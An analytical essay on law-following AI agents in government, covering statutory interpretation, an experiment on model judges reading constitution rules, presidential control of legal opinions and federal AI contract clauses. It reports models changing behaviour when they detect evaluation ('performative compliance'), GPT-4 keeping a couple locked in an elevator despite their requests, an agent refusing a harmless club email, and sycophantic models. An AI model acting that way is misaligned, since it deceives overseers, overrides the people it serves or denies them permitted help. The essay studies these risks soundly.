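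Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined engineers translating a small, fixed set of rules into code before a system went into use, and many doubted this could work for open-textured law. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have removed this obstacle. An agent can search for the law that applies, notice when it changes and ask a human lawyer about a hard case, whereas a coded list covers only the situations its writers foresaw.

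Their evidence includes LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests, in which GPT-4 applied rules correctly to facts 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules themselves only 59.2% of the time. Newer models do much better. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, note that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. These exams do not, however, test whether a model will refuse an order from the people it works for.

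O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following AI agents is strongest in government. Suppose an American prisoner needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight, and the warden, angry at a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop it. The prisoner can sue the warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent runs the prison and does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the agent, because the statute allows suits only against a "person". The staff are not liable either, since the agent deceived them, and in some states the state itself is immune. Human officials also fear prosecution, and a would-be dictator needs soldiers and civil servants who may refuse to cooperate. Replacing these people with AI agents willing to break the law on orders would remove both safeguards.

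An agent needs little skill in interpretation to see that forging a doctor's note is illegal. The proposal helps less with a term such as "income", where the agent would find two defensible readings and its agency would have instructed it to use one of them.

### Letter, spirit and pretence

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) accepts that the law could impose duties on AI agents without making them legal persons. Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts already have this kind of status. The paper questions whether anyone can build an agent that reliably fulfils those duties.

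O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law is a better target for AI than "human values" because legislatures make it democratically and courts can settle what it means. Hernandez Delgado replies that an agent must aim at either the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that aims at the letter may look for the nearest harmful action that the wording does not forbid, while one that aims at the spirit has to judge what each rule is for, which reopens the arguments about values.

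This objection seems too strong. It is much easier to narrow down why a legislature required notice before an agency stops a payment than to decide what is good for people, and lawyers can find the reason in the statute, the parliamentary record and earlier cases. But if an agent gets the reason wrong, a court can correct it only after the agent has acted.

Hernandez Delgado also finds that the proposal gives no technical reason to think obeying the law is easier to teach an agent than any other behaviour. In some experiments, models have detected that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour to pass. An agent might learn this sort of "performative compliance", refusing illegal orders in tests and obeying them later. This is a disadvantage compared with hand-written code such as an ordinary benefits program, which gives the same result whether or not an auditor is watching, unless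 somebody wrote it to do otherwise. Hernandez Delgado therefore wants tests that look for such differences, and monitoring once an agent is in use.

### Where the interpretation happens

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on building legal rules and methods into AI systems. It lists decisions that somebody has to make first, including which country's law applies, which areas of law count, how to interpret them and how much assurance of compliance to require. Even choosing the country can be difficult, because an agent that buys goods online might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, or where its developer or user is.

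The choice of sources can decide a case. If Centrelink had ordered such an agent to run Robodebt in 2017, an agent with only the Act should have refused, because the income test applied to each fortnight. An agent that also had the department's newer legal advice might have obeyed, since that advice supported the scheme. With the tribunal decisions against income averaging as well, it should have refused.

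Training also shapes how a model reads the law. Developers usually write the principles they train it to follow, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the developers' choices are often opaque and get too little public scrutiny. The agency using the model then adds its own instructions, and one such as "treat a doubtful order as lawful unless a court has ruled against it" would settle many cases. One developer's model may also serve dozens of agencies, so a tendency it acquires in training could affect more people than any single encoder's mistake.

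The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues discusses having an agent predict what a court would decide, which might spare its designers from choosing a theory of interpretation. Prediction should work best where courts have decided many similar cases, and they may not have done so for small benefit claims.

### One order, two agents

The workshop report also asks whether a law-following agent should be a textualist or a purposivist. Textualists give most weight to the ordinary meaning of a statute's words, and purposivists to its aim. An invented provision shows what depends on the answer:

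> The agency must not stop a payment unless it has sent the claimant written notice at least 14 days earlier.

On 20 March, a manager orders the agency's AI agent to stop payments that day to everyone on a list, which includes Nadia and Omar. Nadia had told the agency she was moving, but on 1 March it posted the notice to her old address, and it came back unopened. The agency posted Omar's notice on 15 March. He rang the next day to say he had found a job and wanted the payments to stop at once so that he would not have to repay them.

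| | Nadia | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Textualist agent | Stops the payment, because the agency sent the notice 19 days ago | Refuses until 29 March, because the agency sent the notice only five days ago |
| Purposivist agent | Refuses and sends a new notice, because she had no chance to object or prepare | Stops the payment, because he knows about it and has asked for it |

Each agent obeys the half of the order that the other refuses, so they disagree about both people. The labels also do not fully determine the outcome, since a human textualist could argue that posting a letter to an address the agency knows to be wrong is not sending it to the claimant. An agency could stop Nadia's money by changing one word in the agent's instructions, from "purposivist" to "textualist", without changing the statute or any code.

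### Five models and 56 principles

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) studies how language models interpret written principles. It describes a dialogue in which GPT-4 played a robot operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let people come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic. GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them, and still refused to let them out after the user said 16 hours had passed.

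For the main experiment, the Princeton-led team turned 56 principles from the 2023 "constitution" of Anthropic's model Claude into rules, such as that a response must "demonstrate caution and conservative judgment". Five open models (Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B) judged whether ChatGPT's responses in real conversations complied. All five were well behind the best models of late 2026. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. The figure was 94% for a rule that responses must recognise a right to universal equality. Each judge always gave its most probable answer, so random variation did not cause these differences.

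Much of the disagreement was probably about whether a rule applied at all. A response to a request for a cake recipe, for example, will not mention equality. One judge may call this a violation because the response doesn't recognise a right to equality, while another may call it compliant because nothing in the recipe conflicts with that right. Statutes usually specify when they apply, so the 94% probably overstates how often these models would disagree about a statute.

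The team tested the five most disputed rules on 5,000 conversations and measured disagreement by entropy. If a share *p* of the judges answers yes, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one and 0.97 when they split three to two. The team then repeated the test with 12 instructions on how to interpret the rules, based on principles that American lawyers use for statutes. The textualist instruction was to follow the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at a broader intention. The purposivist instruction was to serve the rule's purpose, even against its literal text. The table gives the average entropy for each rule, with the wording shortened.

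| The response must… | No instruction | Textualist | Purposivist | Lowest of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to universal equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| show a desire only for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

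Most instructions reduced disagreement, but none worked best for every rule, and the purposivist one slightly increased disagreement for the rule on human control. Even where disagreement was lowest, the judges still split on many decisions. Without an instruction, they usually favored the purposivist reading when it conflicted with the textualist one, though for a few rules most of their answers favored the textualist reading.

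### Rewriting the rules

He and colleagues also tried to remove ambiguity by changing the rules themselves. For this, a single judge, Qwen2.5-32B, read each rule under all 12 instructions, and the entropy measured how far its 12 answers differed. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful method, the team trained it with a reward that rose when the 12 answers agreed and fell when the new wording departed from the old. These are the selected versions, again shortened:

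| Original | Rewritten | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates them | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
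| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce them | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These reductions are large, and the team measured them on conversations it had not used to develop the wording. But the first rewrite turns a duty to oppose torture into a ban on promoting it. A cake recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, though it clearly satisfies the new one. A legislature that replaced a duty to prevent accidents with a ban on causing them would also get more agreement about who had complied, but it would have changed what the law requires.

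For each selected rewrite, a majority of seven reviewers thought the meaning had not substantially changed. They were less sure about the one on torture, where the average score was 0.43 on a scale from −1 (changed) to 1 (preserved). The last two rewrites are also puzzling, because the disagreement almost vanished even though "prioritise actions that reduce" risks reads no more precisely than "minimise" them. The gain may reflect a quirk of the one model that judged it.

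The other method, which repeatedly prompted the smaller model for better wording, once replaced the rule on long-term risks with a demand for an original "song or rhyme" that teaches good behaviour. The entropy measure rewards agreement whether or not the rule still means what its authors intended, and He and colleagues conclude that people need to review the result.

### Do models judge as people do?

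A model's reading of a rule could be stable and still differ from a jury's or tribunal's. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a comparison of how people and language models judge reasonableness. When jurors decide whether failing to take a precaution was negligent, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to its costs and benefits, although most scholars would weigh those more heavily. The models did the same as the jurors. In other studies, models sometimes differed from people, and the result could depend on which model was used.

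An agent that shares jurors' habits might be suitable where the law leaves a question to a jury's sense of what is reasonable, but less obviously so where tribunal rulings have given a phrase such as "good cause" a special meaning. Some scholars also think the human standard is too low for AI. Under one proposal, an AI system's conduct would be unreasonable if the system injured people more often than the average for all humans and machines doing the same activity.

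### Obeying too well

An agent that reliably follows the law could enforce it more strictly than anyone wanted. The workshop report notes that people often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. The strictest programs in the speed-limit experiment only issued tickets, but a law-following agent could make speeding impossible.

The report also mentions European data protection law, which regulators enforce selectively. Comprehensive automatic monitoring could enforce rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. For example, the volunteer secretary of a football club might ask an agent to email former players about a reunion. If the players had given their addresses only to receive match times, a strict agent might refuse, although no regulator would ever have investigated the email.

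O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the worst of this by not requiring agents to obey every law perfectly. But someone must then decide which laws an agent may bend, and how far. Police officers and prosecutors now make such decisions case by case, whereas a developer would make them for everyone who uses its model. The agent might also apply its tolerance unevenly. The workshop report warns that a model could learn that men commit more violent crime and refuse a man's request that it would accept from a woman.

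### Code and models compared

| | Hand-written code | A model that reads the text |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same inputs give the same result, right or wrong | Two people in the same position may get different results because they described it differently |
| Flexibility | Handles only the facts and exceptions that the encoder provided for | Can consider a reason that nobody foresaw |
| Explanation | The program can list every rule it applied | The model can give reasons in plain English, but something else may have produced the answer |
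| Ease of challenge | If the agency publishes the code, a claimant can point to the faulty line, and correcting it helps everyone | A claimant can argue in ordinary language, but winning may not affect how the agent treats the next person |
| Covert change | Someone has to edit the code or its parameters, which a published version history would reveal | New instructions, new sources or an updated model can change results while the statute and the agency's code stay the same |

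An agency can use both a model and ordinary code. The model could decide whether Jonas, who missed his appointment to help at a road accident, had good cause, and the code could then calculate his benefit. Covert change is the most serious weakness of the model, because even the agency may not notice it. To detect it, the agency could record the model version, instructions and sources behind each decision, and rerun a fixed set of old claims whenever the version, instructions or sources change. If the set included a case like Nadia's, a switch from the purposivist reading to the textualist one would show up immediately.

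### Pairing code with text

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose a way to use code and ordinary legal language together. In a November paper, they describe contracts and other legal instruments in which a coded clause can accompany a plain-language clause without restating it. In one example, the plain-language clause requires an agent to act "as a good agent", while the code requires it to ask five times every 24 hours how many cinema tickets to buy, and to buy none if nobody answers. The code covers only the part that the software will enforce, so nobody has to reduce good conduct to a formula.

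While the agent is running, the coded clause determines whether it may act. If a clause has no code, an evaluator named in the instrument applies the words instead. The evaluator can be a person, a model or a combination. The parties can also use both code and an evaluator, with a responsible person deciding when the code permits an act but the evaluator finds that it breaches the words. In a later dispute, the words prevail unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The system records which version of each clause and evaluator it used, so an auditor can rerun the coded part and check the result.

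Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that the full system still needs empirical testing. They cite an Australian experiment with a simpler design, in which researchers put a fixed layer of software around ten language models. The gap between the models' highest and lowest refusal rates shrank from 95.9 to 21.9 percentage points, and every model became more accurate about what to refuse. This suggests that code outside a model can make different models behave more alike, though language models drafted and audited the test questions.

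Blycha and colleagues would extend the pairing to legislation. Each provision would keep its enacted words, and the code beside it would have only the authority the legislature gave it. But the parties to a contract can read and approve the coded clauses before they sign, while benefit claimants have to accept whatever code the state pairs with the statute. If the code beside the notice rule checks only the date of posting, it will stop Nadia's payment on 20 March, and she will have to challenge the decision before she can benefit from the statute's wording.

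## Whose interpretation government AI should follow

Whether Nadia kept her benefit depended on whether someone had told the agency's agent to read statutes by their words or by their purpose. In a government, that person could work for the agent's developer, the agency, the president, a court or the legislature, and they will not always agree. An invented law shows what depends on the choice:

> The agency must stop paying anyone who keeps a benefit by fraud.

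Recipients have to return a form every three months to confirm their income. This quarter 60,000 people fail to return it. One of them is Lena, who forgot and whose income has not changed. The attorney general, who heads the US Justice Department, issues an opinion that anyone who fails to return the form has concealed information and therefore committed fraud. Before any court has ruled on the point, the head of the agency orders its AI agent to stop all 60,000 payments. Three months later, in a case brought by another recipient, one trial judge holds that forgetting a form is not fraud.

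The opinion is weak because fraud ordinarily requires intent to deceive. But some of the 60,000 left out the form to hide a new job, and the opinion may be right about them.

| Whose reading the agent follows | Before any ruling | After the trial judge's ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | Keeps paying Lena, if it reads "fraud" in the usual way | The same |
| Its prediction of the courts | Keeps paying, if it expects judges to reject the opinion | Keeps paying, with more confidence |
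| The agency's | Stops paying if the agency accepts the opinion | Depends on whether the agency changes its mind |
| The attorney general's | Stops all 60,000 payments | Pays the person who sued and nobody else, unless the attorney general gives way |
| The legislature's | No answer, because the statute does not define fraud | No answer until the legislature amends the statute |
| A human body's, after the agent refuses | Keeps paying until the body decides | The same, with the ruling as evidence |

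Lena does well if the agent relies on its own judgement, but only because the agent happens to be right. O'Keefe and colleagues, who proposed law-following AI, fear that an agent might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them, which could destabilise the legal order. An agent might also find that the law has no answer. And officials would need a way to tell an honest interpretation from a rationalisation.

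### The executive's own lawyers

The February 2025 Executive Functions essay *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch* explains that the president's interpretations of law bind the whole American executive branch because the Constitution makes him responsible for carrying out the laws. He usually delegates this authority to the attorney general, who by custom passes it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Agency lawyers effectively have to accept OLC's interpretations, which gives the office great influence because courts cannot review most of what the executive does.

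OLC is not a court. Its statement of best practices commits it to giving its best understanding of the law but also allows its work to reflect the president's objectives. Still, it has career lawyers and a body of earlier opinions, and it has often blocked what a president wanted. The essay argued that the White House was bypassing the office in early 2025, for example with an order on birthright citizenship that contradicted an OLC opinion. An agent that simply obeys the attorney general would stop Lena's payment even if no career lawyer at OLC had checked the theory about missed forms.

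The same month, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). Section 7 makes the president's and attorney general's opinions on legal questions "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". Employees need authorisation to present a contrary reading as the position of the United States. A White House fact sheet, quoted by the educators' association NAFSA, gave as one reason that separate agencies would no longer adopt conflicting interpretations.

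In *Democratic National Committee v. Donald J. Trump* (2025), three national committees of the Democratic Party challenged section 7, arguing that it threatened the independence of the Federal Election Commission, whose members have to use their own legal judgement. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case in June because nobody had applied the section to the commission or was known to be planning to. The committees therefore had no concrete injury, and the court did not decide whether section 7 was lawful. However, the government's lawyer narrowed the section by telling the court that it operates only through a formal opinion that shows it is meant for the entire executive branch, and that a private message to an agency would not be enough.

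The order does not mention software. It uses a statutory definition of "employee" that, as published by GovInfo, covers officers and individuals appointed in the civil service. An AI agent is neither, and no later rule appears to extend section 7 to AI. As worded, the section binds the officials who instruct the agent but not the agent itself.

Those officials could instruct the AI to follow every formal opinion, with much the same effect, except that no employee could object. The Institute for Law & AI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda published in 2026, points out that employees have exposed many scandals by talking to the press, and that the law protects those who refuse to break it. An agent built only to obey would not go to the press or refuse an illegal order.

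### The agency and *Loper Bright*

Each agency also has a general counsel, its chief legal officer. *Best Practices for Federal Agency General Counsels*, by Bagenstos, Frotman and colleagues, describes general counsels as among the few senior people who see everything their agency does. Lena's agency might know that most people who miss the form return it within a week of a reminder, which makes fraud an unlikely explanation. The attorney general's staff might never learn this. But under section 7, once there is a formal opinion, the general counsel cannot adopt a different reading as the government's position.

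Until 2024, American courts generally had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, a rule called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court overruled it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may learn from the agency's experience. Congress can still give an agency the power to define a term. If the invented law covered "fraud, as defined by the agency in regulations", the agency could choose among defensible definitions, and a court would check only that the agency had stayed within its power.

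*Loper Bright* governs judges and section 7 governs employees, so they do not conflict. But together they mean an AI agent could be following an interpretation that binds every official in the agency even though judges need not defer to it.

### Predicting a court

O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for an agent to predict how a court would decide. Courts have the authority to settle disputed questions, and an agent that follows its prediction defers to them even on questions they have not yet decided.

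Suppose the agent estimates an 85% chance that a court would reject the attorney general's opinion. Lena gets her money if the agent must refuse any order that is more likely than not illegal, but not if it must obey unless it is 95% sure the order is illegal. Someone has to set that threshold. They also have to choose which court's decision the agent should predict, because the judge who hears Lena's case may be easier or harder to persuade than the Supreme Court.

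Some predictions would be accurate but improper. An agent might foresee that the government would win because it could bribe a judge, hide evidence or lie in court, or that the president would pardon whoever was responsible. None of this makes the conduct legal. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the problem to that of federal judges who have to predict how a state's highest court would interpret state law. The federal judges may not base their prediction on the fact that the judge with the deciding vote takes bribes.

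The same reasoning should exclude less dramatic facts. Few of the 60,000 will find a lawyer over a few months' benefit, and the government could settle with those who do before a judge rules. Australia's government kept its income averaging out of court for years by not appealing against the tribunal decisions it lost.

Prediction fails altogether where no court will ever hear the question. If the attorney general had said that recipients in one favoured state *never* commit fraud, whatever they hide, they would all be paid and probably nobody else would lose enough to sue. The challenge to section 7 shows how hard it can be to get a ruling. The committees represented a major party whose campaigns the commission regulates closely, but they could not get one until someone used the section in a way that harmed them.

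An agent's refusal can also keep a legal question out of court. If the agent refuses to carry out any part of an order to stop payments, everyone gets paid and nobody has a reason to sue, so an attorney general who was right about the law gets no judgment confirming it. The government would need to start a test case, perhaps by having an official stop one payment by hand.

In Canada's parliamentary system, the cabinet can take a more direct route by asking the Supreme Court what a federal statute means before anyone is harmed. It could therefore ask about missed forms before stopping any payments. Ministers with a majority in Parliament could also change the definition of fraud fairly quickly. That would settle the matter openly, but largely the same people would then decide how the government reads the statute and whether to rewrite it.

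### One judge and every agent

In the United States, a trial judge's ruling normally binds the government only towards the people in the case. In the 1980s, for example, the Social Security Administration took advantage of this by declining to apply some appeals court rulings on disability benefits to other claimants, even in the regions those courts covered. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions protecting everyone in the country rather than only those who sued. People can still bring class actions, and the Court did not decide whether judges may set aside an agency's rule for everybody.

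If government AI agents were built to adopt each new ruling as their general reading of the law, one trial judge could redirect all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that this would amplify the unusual views of individual judges and spread mistakes further than a decentralised system does. It would also increase the pressure on judges, because so much would depend on each of them.

They suggest that a panel of trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, should be the first to hear disputes about the law governing these agents. Their model is a procedure for certain election cases, in which three judges sit together because the result needs unusually wide public acceptance. They do not specify how many judges should hear AI cases.

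With three judges, the arithmetic looks like this. Suppose that one trial judge in ten would accept the theory that a missed form is fraud. A party that can choose where to bring its case needs to find only one such judge. On a random panel, at least two of the three would have to accept it, and the chance of that is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or about 3%, if the judges vote independently. A panel helps much less with a mistake that is common among judges. If half of them share it, the chance is 50%, the same as with one judge picked at random. Assembling judges from across the country also takes time, and someone has to decide whether Lena gets paid meanwhile.

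The Institute for Law & AI has further ideas about courts in its agenda, mostly posed as questions, including whether government AI could comply automatically with court orders. Automatic compliance would prevent deliberate delay, but the agent would need to know whom an order covers and whether a higher court has suspended it. An agent could comply fully with the ruling in the fraud case by paying only the person who sued and withholding money from the other 59,999.

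Another question on the agenda is how injunctions can remain useful when software acts faster than courts. An agent could stop all the payments in minutes, long before a judge could hold a hearing. A compulsory waiting period before any mass order takes effect would be a crude but probably good remedy. The agenda also suggests giving judges their own AI tools and making sure they know how the executive uses AI.

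The paper asks whether the executive branch's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), or the legal effect of its opinions, needs reform so that biased opinions cannot be used to approve harmful uses of AI. It does not propose a specific reform, and the Constitution may rule some out. Requiring AI agents to act only on published opinions would be a modest start. Recipients' lawyers could then see the theory about missed forms before anyone lost money.

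### The president's preferences in every office

Law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI could give a president far more control than a system of formal opinions does. He starts from the theory that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. In practice, no president could supervise nearly three million employees, who can delay, misunderstand or never hear about an instruction.

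Presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues. An AI model trained on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts could remove this limit by producing a presidential "opinion" on matters he had never considered, such as wetland permits or organic labels. Agencies could run every memo and recommendation through it to check whether they match his priorities. His staff would show him a few of its decisions now and then to keep it accurate. As an early step in this direction, Rozenshtein mentions the Department of Government Efficiency's use of Meta's Llama 2 model in 2025 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about their jobs.

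If such a model inferred from the president's speeches that he would consider a missed form to be fraud, its output would not be a formal opinion, so by the government's own account in court it would have no force under section 7. But Lena's payment could still stop if the agency had built the model into its procedures.

DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, replies in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* that the bigger change will come from information flowing up to the president. DiNapoli expects presidents to have a central model in the Oval Office, connected to separate AI agents for areas such as individual departments, briefings or legal analysis. Most current restrictions on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which do not legally bind a president. Statutes on presidential records and constitutional limits on surveillance would still apply. DiNapoli also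 asks whether a president who defers to the model has given up a judgement the Constitution requires him to make himself.

Together, the two accounts raise the worrying possibility that a legal interpretation could be carried out without anyone having doubted it. A president could ask his model whether a missed form is fraud, and it might agree because models tend to flatter their users, a risk DiNapoli mentions. If he then issued that view as a formal opinion, it would bind every employee, and their AI agents would carry it out.

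### Is presidential control democratic?

The executive order argues that officials with great executive power should answer to the president, and through him to the people, because voters elect him. Rozenshtein finds similar reasoning in recent Supreme Court decisions, which stress that only the president and vice president are elected by the entire nation. He considers it absurd that, by this reasoning, an AI that applied the president's preferences to millions of decisions would be the height of democratic accountability. He argues that professional independence and expert dissent inside the bureaucracy help protect people from tyranny, even though they slow the government down.

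The argument for presidential control is stronger when the law leaves a real choice. If the statute lets the agency send either one reminder or two, it is better for an elected president to choose than for an AI company or an official nobody can vote out. The argument is much weaker for deciding what the statute means. Voters also elected the Congress that put the word "fraud" in the statute, and a president who can redefine the word can undo Congress's work without a vote. The argument is weaker still when the opinion is a model's guess, because the president never made the decision that voters are supposed to judge.

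O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress can constitutionally require the executive to use agents that sometimes refuse to follow the president's reading of the law. Such a requirement might intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. Rozenshtein suggests that courts could read the Constitution as allowing Congress to regulate executive AI. Requiring agents to refuse only plainly illegal orders would probably be easier to defend than requiring them to follow their own reading of the law in every doubtful case.

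### Who can replace the agent

Contracts may settle the matter before any court does. In early 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI contracts. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have allowed use for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred an AI system from refusing work because of its supplier's discretionary policies. A supplier could have argued that its system refused to call Lena a fraudster because of the law, not a company policy, but the agency would have cited the attorney general's opinion in response. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026) asked what would happen if contractors disagreed about what was lawful.

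The June draft pulled back from the broad licence (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). The final clause took effect on 19 October. When it applies, it overrides conflicting company policies (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*). It also lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). An administration that disliked an agent's refusals could therefore switch to a more obedient one.

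The defence wording OpenAI has published, quoted in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), also permits "all lawful purposes". Its limits on surveillance and weapons mostly refer to existing law, so what they prohibit depends on who interprets that law.

Letting AI suppliers decide which interpretation of the law government must follow would be no better. An article on Lawfare asks readers to imagine a president in 2029 whose AI supplier refuses to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. That president should surely be able to use another company. A statute that required every supplier's agent to refuse the same plainly illegal orders would still let the government switch suppliers, but not to one whose agent refuses nothing.

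### Refusing and asking a person

An agent that refuses has to refer the matter to somebody. If that person is an ordinary employee of the executive, section 7 binds them to the attorney general's opinion, so the referral only delays the outcome. The matter needs to go to a body independent enough to disagree with the attorney general, such as a tribunal or the judges' panel.

It also needs time and staff. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department has said that cuts make keeping a human in the loop "untenable" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). At 20 minutes a case, reviewing all 60,000 missed forms would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 12 people. But the body needs to decide only once whether forgetting a form can be fraud, because the question is the same in every case. Staff could then examine the recipients whose records suggest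 they were hiding something.

Congress could avoid the dispute by defining fraud in the statute or naming the body that settles unclear meanings. Its answer would have the most democratic legitimacy, but Congress is slow, and a president can veto limits on his own power. The Institute for Law & AI asks in its agenda whether AI could help Congress draft and negotiate such laws faster.

| Authority | Who gains power | Speed | Uniformity |
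|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own reading | Its developer and whoever instructs it | Immediate | Fairly high with one model, lower with several |
| Court prediction | Courts, but also whoever sets the threshold | Immediate | The same |
| Agency | Its head and general counsel | Days or weeks | Within one agency |
| Attorney general and OLC | The president | Fast once there is an opinion | Across the executive branch |
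| Random panel of judges | Judges, with less for any one of them | Probably months | Nationwide, subject to appeal |
| Legislature | Congress, subject to a veto | Often years | Nationwide |
| Independent human body | The body and whoever appoints it | Slow for individual cases | High if its rulings bind later cases |

Following the attorney general's opinion gives the whole executive branch a single reading fairly quickly, but it puts the most power in one person's hands. One way to limit that power is to treat what the agent should do now as a separate question from who settles what the law means. The agent could follow a formal, published opinion if its reading is defensible, and refuse to follow one that is plainly outside the statute. In doubtful cases where a mistake would be hard to undo, it could leave things as they are until a court or panel rules.

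Suppose each of the 60,000 receives $500 a month, and 5% of them are hiding a job. If the agent keeps paying for the three months before a ruling, the government pays those 3,000 people $4.5 million, some of which it may never recover. If the agent stops, the other 57,000 go without $85.5 million in benefits they were entitled to. The government can sue to recover an overpayment, but Lena may lose her home before she receives what she is owed.
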